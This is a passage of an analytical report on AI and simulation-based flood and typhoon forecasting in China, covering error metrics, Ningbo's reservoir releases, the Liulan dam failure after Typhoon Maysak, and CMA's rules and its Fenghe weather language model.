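The design storms also follow the "Chicago" pattern, in which rain builds to a single peak and then fades, whereas typhoons often bring several bands of rain over a day or more. *Analysis of urban-scale typhoon precipitation characteristics and spatiotemporal patterns* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of typhoon rain in Ningbo, found that current design curves underestimate the contribution of long-lasting rain. An earlier version of the paper also criticizes design patterns such as the Chicago one for ignoring how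 unevenly typhoon rain falls across a city. The paper is about drain design, but the criticism applies equally to a model trained on such storms.

The numbers that describe each storm in Qinhan all concern its peak, so the statistical model gives the same forecast for two storms with identical peaks, even if one follows a day of steady rain. That storm would cause worse flooding, because the soil would be wet and the drains already full. The simulation can include a broken pump or a new road straight away, but the statistical model can't account for either until someone changes the map and runs the simulations again.

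Zhou and colleagues also used a variant of the random forest and combined it with the nearest-neighbour model. They tested the combined model on 15 storms in the mountain valley, and its peak flow at the valley's outlet differed from the simulation's by 4.5% on average. In the largest flood, the simulation gave 67 cubic metres a second and the nearest-neighbour model only 59, probably because it had averaged that flood with smaller ones. In the second largest, the nearest-neighbour model was too high, giving 52 when the simulation gave 45.

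The team chose the outlet because water drains off steep slopes so quickly that most cells in the valley stay almost dry, which any model can predict. Zhou and colleagues warned that scores for the whole map would therefore make the model look better than it is. A claim that a flood model is right for 95% of cells is hard to judge without knowing how many of them flooded.

### What "errors within 15%" covers

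Sun wrote that GAST keeps errors in key quantities such as depth and flow speed within 15% when checked against "extensive monitoring data", which the article doesn't identify. The closest published match is the Qinhan paper, which gives 15% as the limit for the statistical model's average errors in depth and water volume. The paper's test covered only nine depths, from three places in three storms, although the district has 14 water-level gauges.

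The three storms were also small. The wettest hour in any of them brought 10.6 mm, about half of what the paper's formula gives for a storm that occurs every two years. (The paper gives two different totals for one of the storms, 34 mm and 15 mm.) Results from these storms don't show how well the model would perform in the heavier rain for which a city would want it.

Pan and colleagues wrote that the simulation's errors in the same test stayed within 10%, but in their table four of the nine simulated depths are off by more than that. One was 0.51 m where the gauge had recorded 0.45 m, which is 13% too high. The average error over all nine depths was 8.9% for the simulation and 7.7% for the statistical model that had learned from it. A model trained on the simulation has no obvious way to be more accurate than the simulation itself, so the difference is probably due to chance, and nine measurements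 are too few to prove much.

The 15% figure also leaves out the error in the rain forecast, because this test used measured rain. The forecast for the March 2022 storm predicted 33.5 mm, but only 20.6 mm fell, and the forecast was still 24% too high after the team's statistical correction.

Errors in the rain forecast become proportionally larger in the flood forecast. If a storm drops 60 mm and soil and drains can take 40 mm, 20 mm is left on the streets. A forecast that is 20% too high, at 72 mm, gives the flood model 32 mm of water on the streets, which is 60% too much. A forecast that is 20% too low gives it just 8 mm. When the rainfall is close to what soil and drains can take, a modest error can determine whether the map shows a flood at all.

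The team can remove some of these uncertainties in its laboratory, where tanks and channels reproduce rivers, lakes and city drainage. Researchers control the inflow and measure how water levels and speeds change. Hou, Shi and colleagues also compared results from their version of the model with exact mathematical solutions and found good agreement. Such tests show that the program solves its equations correctly, but not whether the map of a real city is right.

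### Haishu during Typhoon Muifa

Typhoon Muifa was a much harder test. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News reported on 14 September 2022 that the storm was due to land that evening near Xiangshan, on the coast south of Ningbo. According to Sun, 367 mm of rain fell across Haishu district. The local flood platform, built around GAST, combined weather forecasts, AI and live measurements to predict flood risk three hours ahead, and kept updating the prediction.

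Sun reported that an assessment after the storm found the predicted risk correct at most locations. The mean relative error in maximum depth was 13%. To get this kind of figure, one takes the difference between the predicted and the observed depth at each place, ignores its sign, divides it by the observed depth and averages the results. For example:

| Place | Observed | Predicted | Relative error |
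|---|---|---|---|
| Underpass | 1.00 m | 0.91 m | 9% |
| Main road | 0.50 m | 0.45 m | 10% |
| Side street | 0.20 m | 0.24 m | 20% |

The average is 13%. The side street has the largest relative error but the smallest error in centimetres, and 4 cm there would hardly matter. The 9 cm error in the underpass could matter more if it led a driver to think the water was passable.

If the model also predicted 30 cm of water in a fourth street that stayed dry, the relative error there would be 0.30 divided by zero. That street has to be left out, so the average is still 13%, and it would be the same with a hundred such streets. The figure also doesn't measure timing. If the water reached the predicted maximum depth two hours late, the error would be zero.

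A threat score covering both flooded and dry streets would reflect false alarms. Sun's claim about "most locations" is the closest thing to such a score, but the article doesn't say how many locations there were, how many of the mismatches were unpredicted floods, or who carried out the assessment.

Liu and colleagues published a more detailed check for the same day. They ran GAST with rainfall measured from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. and compared the maximum water depths it calculated with observations at five places.

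| Place | Observed | Simulated | Error relative to observed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashani | 0.29 m | 0.26 m | −10% |
| Tuyuan estate | 0.54 m | 0.52 m | −4% |
| 46 Xibei Street | 0 m | 0 m | none |
| Shangshu Street | 0.41 m | 0.45 m | +10% |
| Guangren | 0.68 m | 0.78 m | +15% |

The paper gives the last error as 12.8%, which is what one gets by dividing the 10 cm difference by the simulated depth instead of the observed one. The four flooded places have an average error of just under 10%, so Sun's 13% must come from other locations or another run. (The misprinted 12.8% would also round to 13%, but that may be a coincidence.)

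For two of the places, the team compared the whole simulated rise and fall of the water with observations using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that does no better than a constant guess at the average observed depth. GAST scored 0.87 at Dashani and 0.73 at Shangshu Street. This is the best published evidence that the simulation gets the timing roughly right in a typhoon, and it includes one place that was correctly simulated as dry. But five places are very few for a city district, and the simulation used measured rain rather than forecast rain, so the result shows only how GAST performs once the rain is known.

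The Haishu platform is also separate from the AI system that advises on Ningbo's reservoirs. Global Times described that system a few days after the article on GAST.

### Pumps, mountain torrents and dam breaks

In Qinhan, the local government connected GAST to a platform for managing rain and floods. Sun reported that during a rainstorm warning in July 2022, officials used its forecasts to plan emergency drainage and to watch the places most likely to flood instead of making routine rounds.

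For the storm of March 2022, Pan and colleagues' statistical model estimated 2,277 cubic metres of water at a low-lying spot by a hospital in Qinhan, and the measured volume was 2,197. A mobile pump that moves 500 cubic metres an hour would need about four and a half hours to clear either amount. The crew there pumped for about five hours. An error of 10% or even 20% is harmless for this kind of planning, because the city mainly needs to know where to send its pumps before the roads flood.

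Mountain torrents leave less time. They cause about 70% of the deaths and disappearances in China's floods, according to Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI大模型在山洪灾害风险辨识与预警中的应用探讨*. Zhou and colleagues trained on simulations because few floods have been measured in the valley they studied, which covers less than 6 square kilometres. The same approach could work for thousands of similar valleys without long records.

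The simulation scored 0.78 on the Nash–Sutcliffe measure when tested against the flood of 15 July 2012, but its flood peak came about half an hour late. In such a small valley, half an hour can be most of the warning time. The statistical model carries over errors like this one, in addition to its own 4.5% difference from the simulation.

The simulation takes 28 minutes to compute ten hours of flooding in the valley, which would be fast enough for a single rain forecast issued half a day ahead. The statistical model is more useful when forecasters have an ensemble of rain forecasts. Running 50 of them through the simulation one after another would take more than 23 hours, while the statistical model could do it in under two minutes. The results would give officials a rough probability of flooding for each village.

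GAST can also simulate the flood from a broken dam, whether the dam collapses suddenly or erodes gradually. Only the simulation suits this task, because a city or valley has no store of past dam breaks to compare with. The calculation is slower than for rain because deep, fast water requires shorter time steps. Where water is 10 m deep and moves at 10 m/s, the longest safe time step on 5 m cells falls from 0.6 to about 0.13 seconds, so each hour of flooding needs nearly five times as many steps.

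For reservoirs such as Liulan and Yunbiao, which collapsed in the floods after Typhoon Maysak, a dam-break simulation could show in advance which villages lie in the water's path and how many minutes they would have before it arrived. But engineers have to enter the width of the breach and how fast it opens, and GAST can't predict whether a dam will fail.

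## From a flood forecast to reservoir releases and evacuations

A dam is safer if its operator makes room for a flood before it arrives, but this means releasing water based on a rain forecast that may be wrong.

### How Ningbo plans its releases

Ningbo, the coastal city where GAST maps street flooding in Haishu district, has limited water supplies. Jiang Yutian, a department director at the city's institute for planning waterworks, told the state broadcaster CCTV that its reservoir software has to keep recalculating a balance. Releasing too much water before a storm may leave the city short afterward, while releasing too little may leave the reservoirs without enough room for the floodwater, according to Global Times.

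The software uses rain forecasts and current water levels to calculate how much water to release now, how much the reservoirs can store later, and how much room will remain when the flood peaks. It updates its advice every five minutes, and human dispatchers adjust the releases. They also have a digital twin, a computer copy of the city's 16 main flood-control reservoirs. It uses live measurements to show which reservoirs are nearly full and which still have room.

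A complete scenario for the Yong River basin used to take five to ten minutes to compute, too slow for updates every five minutes. A new AI model takes five to ten seconds, so dispatchers could compare 30 to 60 release plans between updates. Global Times doesn't explain how the model works or give figures for its accuracy. A sixtyfold gain in speed would fit a statistical model trained on simulated floods, like the faster of GAST's two methods, but better processors could account for some of the gain.

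### What an error in the rain forecast does to a release

Suppose a reservoir has 20 million cubic metres of spare capacity and the rain forecast implies an inflow of 30 million. The operator releases 10 million before the flood arrives, which takes 24 hours at a steady flow of about 116 cubic metres a second.

Suppose a reservoir has 20 million cubic metres of free space and the forecast inflow is 30 million, so the operator releases 10 million before the flood. If 36 million arrive, 6 million do not fit, and the operator has to send them downstream in the middle of the flood. If 24 million arrive, 6 million cubic metres of space stay empty, and the city has lost water it may need in a dry autumn. The ideal release would have been 16 million in the first case and 4 million in the second. In both cases the error is 6 million, which is 20% of the forecast inflow but 60% of the operator's release.

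A faster computer would have recommended the same 10 million, because it would have used the same rain forecast. Faster calculation helps only when the forecast changes, and even then it helps much less than getting the new forecast earlier. If the expected inflow rises to 36 million when the operator is halfway through the release, with 12 hours to go, the operator has to release another 11 million cubic metres in that time, at 255 cubic metres a second. If the original release continued for ten minutes while the software worked this out, the required flow would be 257 cubic metres a second. If the new rain forecast came six hours later, the required flow would be 394.

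The speed of Ningbo's new model would matter more with an ensemble of rain forecasts. Fifty scenarios would have taken the old model four to eight hours, but would take the new one four to eight minutes. The operator would have 50 possible inflows instead of one. For example, they might average 30 million cubic metres, with five exceeding 36 million.

The right release depends on which mistake is worse. Let each cubic metre that doesn't fit do nine times as much harm as a cubic metre of water released for nothing, and let *p* be the chance that the flood will need a little more space. Making that space is worthwhile as long as

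9 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which means as long as *p* is above 10%. Five forecasts out of 50 is exactly 10%, so the operator should make room for 36 million and release 16 million instead of 10. With a single forecast of 30 million, there would be no way to calculate this.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the ensemble. If its forecasts are too similar, as those of FuXi-ENS often were for typhoon tracks, perhaps only one of the 50 would exceed 36 million when the real chance was one in ten. The operator would then release too little water. Global Times mentions rain forecasts but doesn't say whether Ningbo's software uses an ensemble.

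Managing 16 reservoirs together helps when a forecast puts rain in the wrong place. If a band of rain falls 30 km further north than forecast, one reservoir gets more water than expected and another gets less. Dispatchers can hold water back at the second so that the river downstream has room for what the first must release. They have far fewer options if the whole basin gets more rain than forecast.

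### The water ministry's digital twins and Tianhe

The Ministry of Water Resources is extending digital twins to rivers, lakes and waterworks across the country. In the northern part of the Pearl River basin in southern China, a system called HydroMPM simulates 72 hours of flooding within three minutes, according to China Radio International's *KI-Technologie verändert Chinas Hochwasserbekämpfung* (2026). Its full name, "Hydro Multi Processes Modeling", suggests that it simulates how water moves, like the core of GAST. The ministry says its digital twins in general combine big data, cloud computing and AI, but the article doesn't attribute HydroMPM's speed to AI.

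Wang Rong, deputy head of the ministry's information centre, said the ministry had issued 549,000 flood forecasts and 2,437 water-level warnings since the start of the 2026 flood season. She said all the warnings had reached flood-control staff promptly and accurately, but this doesn't show how many floods came without a warning. China Radio International also credits the twins with helping hold back more than 81 billion cubic metres of floodwater in recent years. Dams would have held back much of that water without the software, so the figure doesn't show how much the twins added.

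AI has a clearer role in two other products. Rongxin Datainfo, a Beijing company, sells a platform run by an AI agent. The platform uses rainfall, river levels, weather forecasts and maps of flood risk to draw up risk maps, and can automatically send warnings to the responsible authorities. The company's chief executive, Cheng Lili, said about a dozen provinces and regions use it, including Henan and Sichuan.

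The other is Tianhe, a large language model from the company that runs the South-to-North Water Diversion, the canals and pipelines that carry water from the Yangtze basin to northern China. Xinhua's *China's mega water diversion project upgrades its "smart brain"* (2026) reported that version 2 uses data from 27 satellites and 237 weather radars during floods and has cut the time needed to assess rain and river levels from hours to minutes. Tianhe combines live data with scientific models, so a simulation probably still calculates how the water moves, while the language model collects the results and describes them in words.

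Tianhe can also suggest which gates to open. Xinhua describes this feature in connection with water quality, for which the system tracks pollution and algae along the route. The feature therefore isn't evidence that a language model advises on flood releases. The company unveiled version 2 in November 2026, after the summer floods. The report gives no error rate for Tianhe's advice.

### What forecasters expected from Maysak

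The floods after Typhoon Maysak tested every step from forecast to evacuation. The reservoir failures at Liulan and Yunbiao caused most of the deaths. China's emergency responses range from Level IV, the lowest, to Level I, and its weather warnings rise from blue through yellow and orange to red.

On 2 July, four days before the Liulan dam broke, the Ministry of Water Resources activated a Level IV response in Guangdong, Guangxi and Hainan. Maysak was still a tropical depression, but forecasts predicted exceptionally heavy rain in parts of all three from 3 to 6 July. The ministry told local authorities to prepare for floods on small rivers and to keep reservoirs safe, according to China Daily's *China activates Level-IV flood emergency response for Guangdong, Guangxi, Hainan* (2026).

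The track forecast was good. Xinhua's *China renews yellow alert for Typhoon Maysak* (2026) reported that on 3 July the National Meteorological Center expected Maysak to cross Hainan and land again near the border between Guangxi and Vietnam on the evening of the 4th. The typhoon came ashore just on the Vietnamese side at about 9 p.m. on the 4th and soon crossed into Guangxi.

By midday on 4 July, officials were warning that rain in parts of Guangxi might break records for the time of year. But the national flood headquarters kept its response at Level IV, according to Global Times' *Typhoon Maysak to make second landfall in Guangxi* (2026). At 6 p.m. the National Meteorological Center forecast 250 to 400 mm of rain in parts of southern Guangxi over the 24 hours from 8 p.m. The weather service and the water ministry also issued an orange warning for flash floods, CCTV News reported in *五预警齐发！*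 (2026).

At 6 a.m. on 5 July, the center moved its forecast area of heaviest rain inland, predicting 250 to 400 mm in parts of central and eastern Guangxi between 8 a.m. that day and 8 a.m. on the 6th, according to CCTV News' *台风黄色预警持续* (2026). At 8 a.m., Guangxi's forecasters raised their rain warning to the second-highest level and named Nanning, the regional capital, among the cities at risk. The region's hydrologists had warned at 3:30 a.m. that small and medium-sized rivers in Nanning and nine other cities could flood badly. Xinhua published both warnings.

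Over the same 24 hours, 713.3 mm of rain fell on a village in Binyang, a county in Nanning, according to Shenzhen News' *广西多地持续暴雨* (2026). That is 78% more than the top of the forecast range. A gauge above the Liulan reservoir, in neighbouring Hengzhou, recorded 862.5 mm in its wettest 24 hours, more than twice the top of the range.

The forecasters had the right day and the right part of Guangxi but badly underestimated the peak rainfall. They also couldn't tell reservoir operators which valley would get the heaviest rain. In the release example, the inflow was 20% above the forecast. An operator who had prepared for 400 mm at Liulan would have faced an error several times larger than that.

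None of these bulletins mentions AI. CMA's forecasters routinely compare AI weather models with physics models, so AI may have influenced the figure of 250 to 400 mm, but no source shows that it did. The sources therefore don't support attributing either the good track forecast or the poor rainfall forecast to AI.

### The night at Liulan

*一座水库的失守* (2026), by the independent Chinese outlet Shuiping Jiyuan, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The outlet's reporters interviewed villagers, collected copies of the reservoir's notices and drew on other Chinese media, including the newspaper Southern Weekend. The last entry in this timeline comes from Xinhua's *South China's Guangxi raises flood response to top level after reservoir breach* (2026).

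| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July, 5:50 p.m. | The reservoir station announces a release for 10 p.m. |
| About 6:30 p.m. | A villager finds the water up to the five spillway gates, all of them closed |
| 8:30 p.m. | The first release begins, 90 minutes earlier than announced |
| 6 July, 5:07 a.m. | The station announces that it will open all five gates fully at 6 a.m. |
| About 5:50 a.m. | Staff discover a fault, and not all the gates open fully |
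| 8:30 to 9 a.m. | The water reaches the top of the dam and then flows over it |
| About 10:20 a.m. | The dam has two breaches, each about 50 m wide |
| 11:30 a.m. | Nanning raises its flood response from Level III to Level I |

Accounts differ on when the dam broke, and the time remains uncertain. Sixth Tone's *Four Dead, Eight Missing as Typhoon Maysak Batters Guangxi* (2026) reports that the dam had a 50 m gap as early as 9 a.m. Whichever account is correct, the city moved to its highest response level only after the dam had broken.

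At the flood's peak, 4,920 cubic metres of water a second flowed into the reservoir, 2.8 times what it could discharge at the highest water level it was designed for. Its discharge capacity at that level was therefore about 1,760 cubic metres a second. Even with every gate fully open, the reservoir would have been gaining about 3,160 cubic metres a second at the peak, or 11 million cubic metres an hour.

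Opening all the gates at midnight instead of 6 a.m. would still have helped. At its design flow of 1,469 cubic metres a second, the spillway would release about 32 million cubic metres in six hours. The actual gain would have been smaller, because some water was already going out and the flow is weaker when the reservoir is lower. It would have been less than three hours' worth of the surplus at the peak. Opening the gates earlier might have saved the dam or only delayed the breach, and nobody can tell which without hourly inflow figures for that night.

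It is also unclear how much water the staff could have released on 3 or 4 July. The villager's account suggests that the water had only just reached the spillway gates on the evening of the 5th. If so, the staff could not have used the spillway to lower the reservoir any earlier and would have had to use the smaller outlets.

Xie Zhijie, the head of the station, told Southern Weekend that he had not opened all the gates during the night partly because no order came from his superiors. He said he should have opened them first and reported afterwards. A flood expert told the same newspaper that the choice was very hard. The river below could not carry the flow from five open gates, and arrangements for warning and evacuating people were poor, so a full release in the dark could have killed people, and the station would have been responsible.

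A better inflow forecast on the afternoon of 5 July could have changed the decision by giving officials daylight to evacuate the villages. The station could then have opened the gates with much less risk. But this would still have required someone with the authority to order the release to trust the forecast, and the gates to work.

Some villagers suspected that the station had held back water to protect a fish farm in the reservoir. Shuiping Jiyuan found no evidence of this. The farm's contract gave the station full control over flood releases, and the farmers denied having any influence on them.

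### The dam and the people below it

Both dams that failed date from 1958 and are made entirely of compacted earth, officials said at a briefing reported in National Business Daily's *广西回应六蓝水库现状* (2026). Water flowing over such a dam washes away the downstream slope and opens a gap that widens quickly. According to one of the accounts that Shuiping Jiyuan collected, gaps at the eastern end and in the middle of the Liulan dam widened to 50 m and more than 100 m, respectively, in less than 20 minutes.

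The authorities had known of problems for years. A project to strengthen Liulan, budgeted at 73.6 million yuan, began in 2009 but never passed its final inspection. According to a 2020 safety assessment, nobody had formally checked the monitoring equipment installed during that work. A map on the wall of the reservoir station marked major risks at both places where the dam later gave way. The station had only 45 permanent staff for 74 posts. Weather models and flood simulations would not have fixed these problems, although better monitoring data might have shown earlier that the dam was in danger.

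The 5:07 a.m. notice went to the surrounding townships 53 minutes before the full release. Chinese media cited by Sixth Tone also reported about an hour's warning. But a resident of Dutian, a village beside the dam, said in *六蓝水库水位已降到大坝基岩以下* (2026) that the order to evacuate came only at 9 or 10 a.m. Earlier messages had warned of a release without ordering an evacuation, so many people had made no preparations, and the whole village was under water in less than half an hour. Most residents got up the hillside in time, and Shuiping Jiyuan reported no casualties in Dutian.

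The wording of the warning mattered as well as its timing. People told only that a reservoir will release water may stay away from the river but not leave home, as they would know to do if told that the dam might fail. A flood model could help by listing the villages that a release or a dam failure would reach, but officials would still have to tell residents which one to expect.

Landslides cut off roads, electricity and phone signal in villages upstream, so villagers could not receive messages or ask for help. One village official walked for more than five hours to find a signal. Systems that deliver warnings automatically, like Rongxin's, depend on networks that a severe flood can destroy.

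By 10 a.m. on 7 July, the authorities had moved 53,808 people in Hengzhou and had 660 left to move, according to Xinhua's *4 dead, 8 missing after torrential rain hits south China's Guangxi* (2026). The count doesn't show how many left before the water arrived.

Downstream, the city of Guigang had more time. It went to Level I at 8 a.m. on 7 July because hydrologists expected the Yu River to peak there about 15 hours later, at 6.3 m above the warning level, as Global Times' *S.China's Guangxi upgrades flood warning to red alert amid torrential rain* (2026) reported. A peak on a large river is much easier to predict than a cloudburst because gauges upstream have already measured the water. Guigang evacuated 205,000 people during the floods and confirmed 23 deaths, according to Zhang.

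There is no official explanation of the Liulan disaster yet. On 24 July the State Council set up an inquiry under the Ministry of Emergency Management to establish the causes and review officials' efforts to prevent, handle and respond to the disaster (Xinhua's *State Council establishes special team to investigate deadly south China reservoir breach* (2026)). Four days later, Liu's *China turns to public for help in deadly dam collapse probe* (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that investigators were asking the public for information. Until the inquiry publishes its findings, the account of the gates and the missing order rests on journalists' interviews, including one with a man who may be blamed.

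A similar inquiry took almost eleven months to investigate a flood that killed 32 people at an elderly care home in Beijing's Miyun district in July 2025. Xinhua's *Report on fatal flood disaster at Beijing elderly care center released* (2026) lists inadequate flood monitoring and early warning, poor patrols of the river embankments and an ineffective early response among the findings. Investigators held 17 officials accountable. Most of these failures occurred in the steps between issuing a forecast and protecting the people at risk, as did several of those reported at Liulan.

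### Moving 715,351 people for Noul

Three weeks after Maysak, Guangdong evacuated 715,351 people for Typhoon Noul, about 13 times as many as Hengzhou had moved by 7 July. Noul was a much more obvious threat. Its winds reached 45 metres per second at landfall, compared with 28 for Maysak at its landfall in Vietnam. Strong wind threatens a whole stretch of coast, and officials can identify that stretch from the track forecast.

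The accuracy of the track forecast determines how much coast officials have to prepare. CMA's usual track error is about 60 km a day ahead. If errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, officials who want a 90% chance of including the landfall point have to cover about 160 km of coast, plus the width of the storm's dangerous winds. For Noul, the average error was only 40 km. If every forecast were that accurate, officials could cover 105 km instead of 160, and many people could stay at home. But officials only learned afterwards how accurate the Noul forecasts were, so they had to plan for the usual error.

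Evacuations for rain can't follow such a simple rule, because the area to evacuate depends on which valley gets the heaviest rain and on the condition of the dam above it.

The evacuation figure for Noul includes people whose homes the storm never damaged and doesn't show when they left, so it can't be used to judge whether the warnings worked better than they had in Guangxi. The timing is clearer for Bavi, when Zhejiang moved people at least fifteen hours before landfall. No source attributes either evacuation to an AI forecast.

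## Rules, trials and exports of AI forecasts

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) decides which AI models its forecasters use, and only government weather stations may issue forecasts and warnings to the Chinese public. A company or university therefore has to persuade CMA to use its model before the model can influence an official warning.

### The route into service

CMA issued an AI work plan in July 2023. The plan called for a development roadmap by 2025 and set a further goal for 2030, according to Global Times' *China’s AI weather forecasting model front-runner worldwide*. The models Fenglei, Fengqing and Fengshun followed in 2024. In *AI + Meteorology*, a presentation for CMA, Pan (2025) credits Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Huawei with innovations behind CMA's models.

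Before a model enters daily use, CMA holds an operational review in which experts question the developers and judge whether the system is ready. When the Fengqing ensemble passed in October 2026, Zhao Guangli reported that it met the conditions for service, which doesn't mean that forecasters had started using it. The test period ran to August 2026 and included the storms Maysak, Noul and Dolphin. The published scores are averages, so they don't show how the ensemble would have handled those storms.

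The city of Beijing's call for proposals, *2026年度AI+气象“揭榜挂帅”专项榜单* (2026), sets the scores that a new nowcasting model must reach. When forecasting rain of at least 20 mm an hour up to three hours ahead, the model needs a threat score of at least 0.2 and must predict such rain less than twice as often as it occurs.

Two very different models could pass. If such rain occurs 100 times, one could forecast it 199 times and be right 50 times, while another could forecast it 100 times and be right 34 times. Professional forecasters will therefore compare the new model with existing products, and the new model has to come first in at least 70% of weather events. It then has to run live during the flood season, from June to September 2027, which is a better test than past weather because nobody can choose which storms it is tested on.

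### The model trials

CMA also runs public trials of models from outside the agency. Its first trial, under way by January 2025, had 14 entrants. CMA scored them on temperature, wind speed, humidity and other variables, updating the scores daily and posting detailed reports monthly, according to The Star. The best models get priority for use in provincial weather bureaus, and their developers get priority access to official data. That access is a strong reason to take part, since many developers struggle to get data.

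Pangu was second in May 2025. The other leading models included FuXi, Puyun from the Hangzhou startup Meta Carbon, and Sphere Fusion Forecast, which CMA, Tsinghua and the American chipmaker Nvidia built together. FuXi's chief scientist, Zhao Yangyang, told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that FuXi had come first overall. The entry was probably FuXi 2.0, which has a grid of about 10 km and hourly forecasts.

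Daily scores make it hard for a developer to advertise one lucky forecast and ignore the rest, as Techwind may have done with Dolphin. But an overall ranking depends on how the organizer weights the variables. If one model scores 90 for temperature and 60 for wind, and another scores 80 and 75, the second wins with equal weights, by 77.5 to 75. If temperature counts three times as much as wind, the first wins by 82.5 to 78.75. CMA set the rules for a contest that included its own model, so the separate scores are more useful than the ranking. A flood forecaster would want to know which model was best for heavy rain, and couldn't tell that from good scores for temperature and humidity.

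CMA launched a second trial on 29 April 2026 to move AI models from research into daily forecasting faster, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026). Zhao Guangli reported from the opening meeting in June that the trial has separate contests for forecasts up to 3 hours, up to 15 days and from 15 to 60 days ahead. Teams from any country can enter. CMA supplies radar images, satellite data, current observations and its own reanalysis, so teams can train on Chinese data instead of ERA5. Teams without a supercomputer can compete because the National Supercomputing Internet provides computing power.

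This trial is the first to assess ensembles and their estimates of uncertainty. The organizers plan to distribute material and check all forecasts centrally. If every model also starts from the same initial state, the scores will show which network is better. Neither account of the launch gives results.

### Who may publish a forecast

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, jointly issued the Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services on 23 April 2025. The measures took effect on 1 June. CMA's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025) describes them as the country's first departmental regulation on AI in a specific sector and the first legal standard for AI weather services in any member of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

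The Measures cover AI weather services in China and the seas under its jurisdiction, according to MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025). CMA supervises the services. It must also build a database for AI in meteorology and promote cooperation between researchers and companies while protecting intellectual property, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted order No. 45 on Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Service*. Supervision is stricter where errors are more dangerous. Pan gives disaster forecasting as an example of a high-risk use and tourist weather apps as a low-risk one.

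The table lists the main duties of a company that provides such a service, as Pan describes them.

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| The service | Register it with the provincial weather authority |
| Data | Obtain data legally, with labels for its source, ownership and permitted uses |
| Algorithms | Register them and assess their security, as national rules require |
| AI-generated products | Label them as such |
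| Public forecasts and warnings | Pass on those from official weather stations |

*China’s Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, also lists rules on network security, reviewing information before its release and handling complaints.

The last duty in the table comes from an older law, the Meteorology Law. Article 22 requires official stations to issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings, and forbids anyone else to do so. Techwind can use FengWu to advise industrial customers, but it could not legally have issued its own public warning that Dolphin would hit Yuhuan.

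Pan defends this "single-voice principle" by arguing that competing forecasts could lead to fragmented or exaggerated messages for which nobody is accountable. The argument is strongest for warnings. If two apps gave conflicting advice about whether to leave, some people would lose time deciding which to believe. But the principle also leaves the public with no legal alternative when the official forecast is wrong. Outsiders also find it harder to show that they can do better, because they can't publish their forecasts before the event.

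The same principle affects how officials grade weather apps, which more than 70% of the public used, according to a 2023 survey. Under the technical standard *新媒体（APP）气象服务质量评价技术规范*, routine weather information makes up 40% of an app's main score, and "content consistency" makes up 35% of that part, or 14% of the main score. This item measures the consistency of three-day forecasts of weather and temperature, presumably with the official ones. If so, an app could lose points for showing a more accurate AI forecast.

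None of the duties in the table concerns accuracy. Labelling a forecast as AI-produced doesn't show readers how often such forecasts are right. Pan lists a quality inspection system for AI among what weather services still need to build. Pan's presentation dates from September 2025, three months after the Measures took effect. In it, Pan mentions no penalties or other enforcement and describes the practice of regulation as still developing.

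### Fenghe and the wording of warnings

CMA also wants AI to explain forecasts to people. Fenghe is its large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. *AI-powered Meteorological Service System 'Fenghe'* (Li, 2025) reported its debut in late 2025. In one example, Fenghe advises a family driving from Shanghai to a lake in northern China during a thunderstorm. It suggests indoor attractions and a route that avoids flooded stretches of motorway.

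Fenghe is a language model and doesn't compute the weather. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In basic training, it learns to give a high probability to the token that came next in a real text. By contrast, developers train weather models such as Pangu by penalizing a forecast that is 10 °C wrong more than one that is 1 °C wrong.

This difference affects the kinds of mistakes each model makes. Suppose a language model turns a forecast of 150 mm of rain into "50 mm" in a 40-token warning. The other 39 tokens may be correct and the warning reads well, but it understates the rain by two-thirds. A poor weather forecast often disagrees with other models, which gives forecasters a reason to doubt it, but the wording of a fluent warning doesn't show that its number is wrong.

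To answer a question about tomorrow's rain, Fenghe has to work out which place and time the user means, request the forecast from another program, and put the result into words. Software can check the last step by comparing every number, place and time in the text with the original forecast. Advice, such as whether to stay at home or leave, is much harder to check. Fenghe also repeats any error in the forecast it receives.

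CMA's Public Meteorological Service Center built Fenghe with partners including the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, and based it on Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air model. PMSCCMA's *FengHe*, the center's page for the model on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 106 billion parameters. The model uses only about 12 billion of them for each token, because part of its network is divided into 128 smaller "experts" and it selects 8 of them each time. The center trained it further on 50 million tokens from weather books, technical standards, warnings and service reports, and on 490,000 examples of instructions. Li wrote of a "trillion-scale" body of weather text. If that means a trillion tokens, it is 20,000 times the 50 million listed on the page, and it may refer to the data used to train the original GLM model.

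Fenghe passed CMA's expert review on 9 September 2026, according to IT Home's *全球首个千亿级参数气象服务垂域模型* (2026), which relayed CMA's announcement. The reviewers cited its stable operation in trials, its completed registration with the internet regulator, and its advantage over general-purpose language models in understanding requests, writing texts and reasoning about weather.

Fenghe scored higher overall than "mainstream" general models on the center's own test of 1,076 questions, but that is a weak basis for trusting it with warnings. General models improve quickly, so the result depends on which ones the center chose. A forecaster would also need to know how often Fenghe changes a number or leaves out a place at risk, and neither the announcement nor the description of the test includes an error rate.

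Better-worded warnings could still save lives. Before the Liulan dam broke, villagers in Dutian received messages about a water release but no order to leave. *中国气象局发布“风和”模型 启动全球开源计划* (Gao, 2026) reports that CMA wants Fenghe to turn complicated warnings into plain safety advice. But Fenghe's advice to the villagers could have included the risk of dam failure only if someone had given it that information.

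CMA had already released Fenghe's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, on 17 July. The China Meteorological Administration's *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off* (2026) calls Fenghe the first open weather language model with about a hundred billion parameters. The licence permits commercial use and modification. The center forbids using the model to write fake warnings, but it has no practical way to stop people who have downloaded the weights, and the Measures don't apply abroad. Early on, the Hugging Face page showed only 178 downloads in a month, although the weights are also available elsewhere.

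### MAZU and forecasts for other countries

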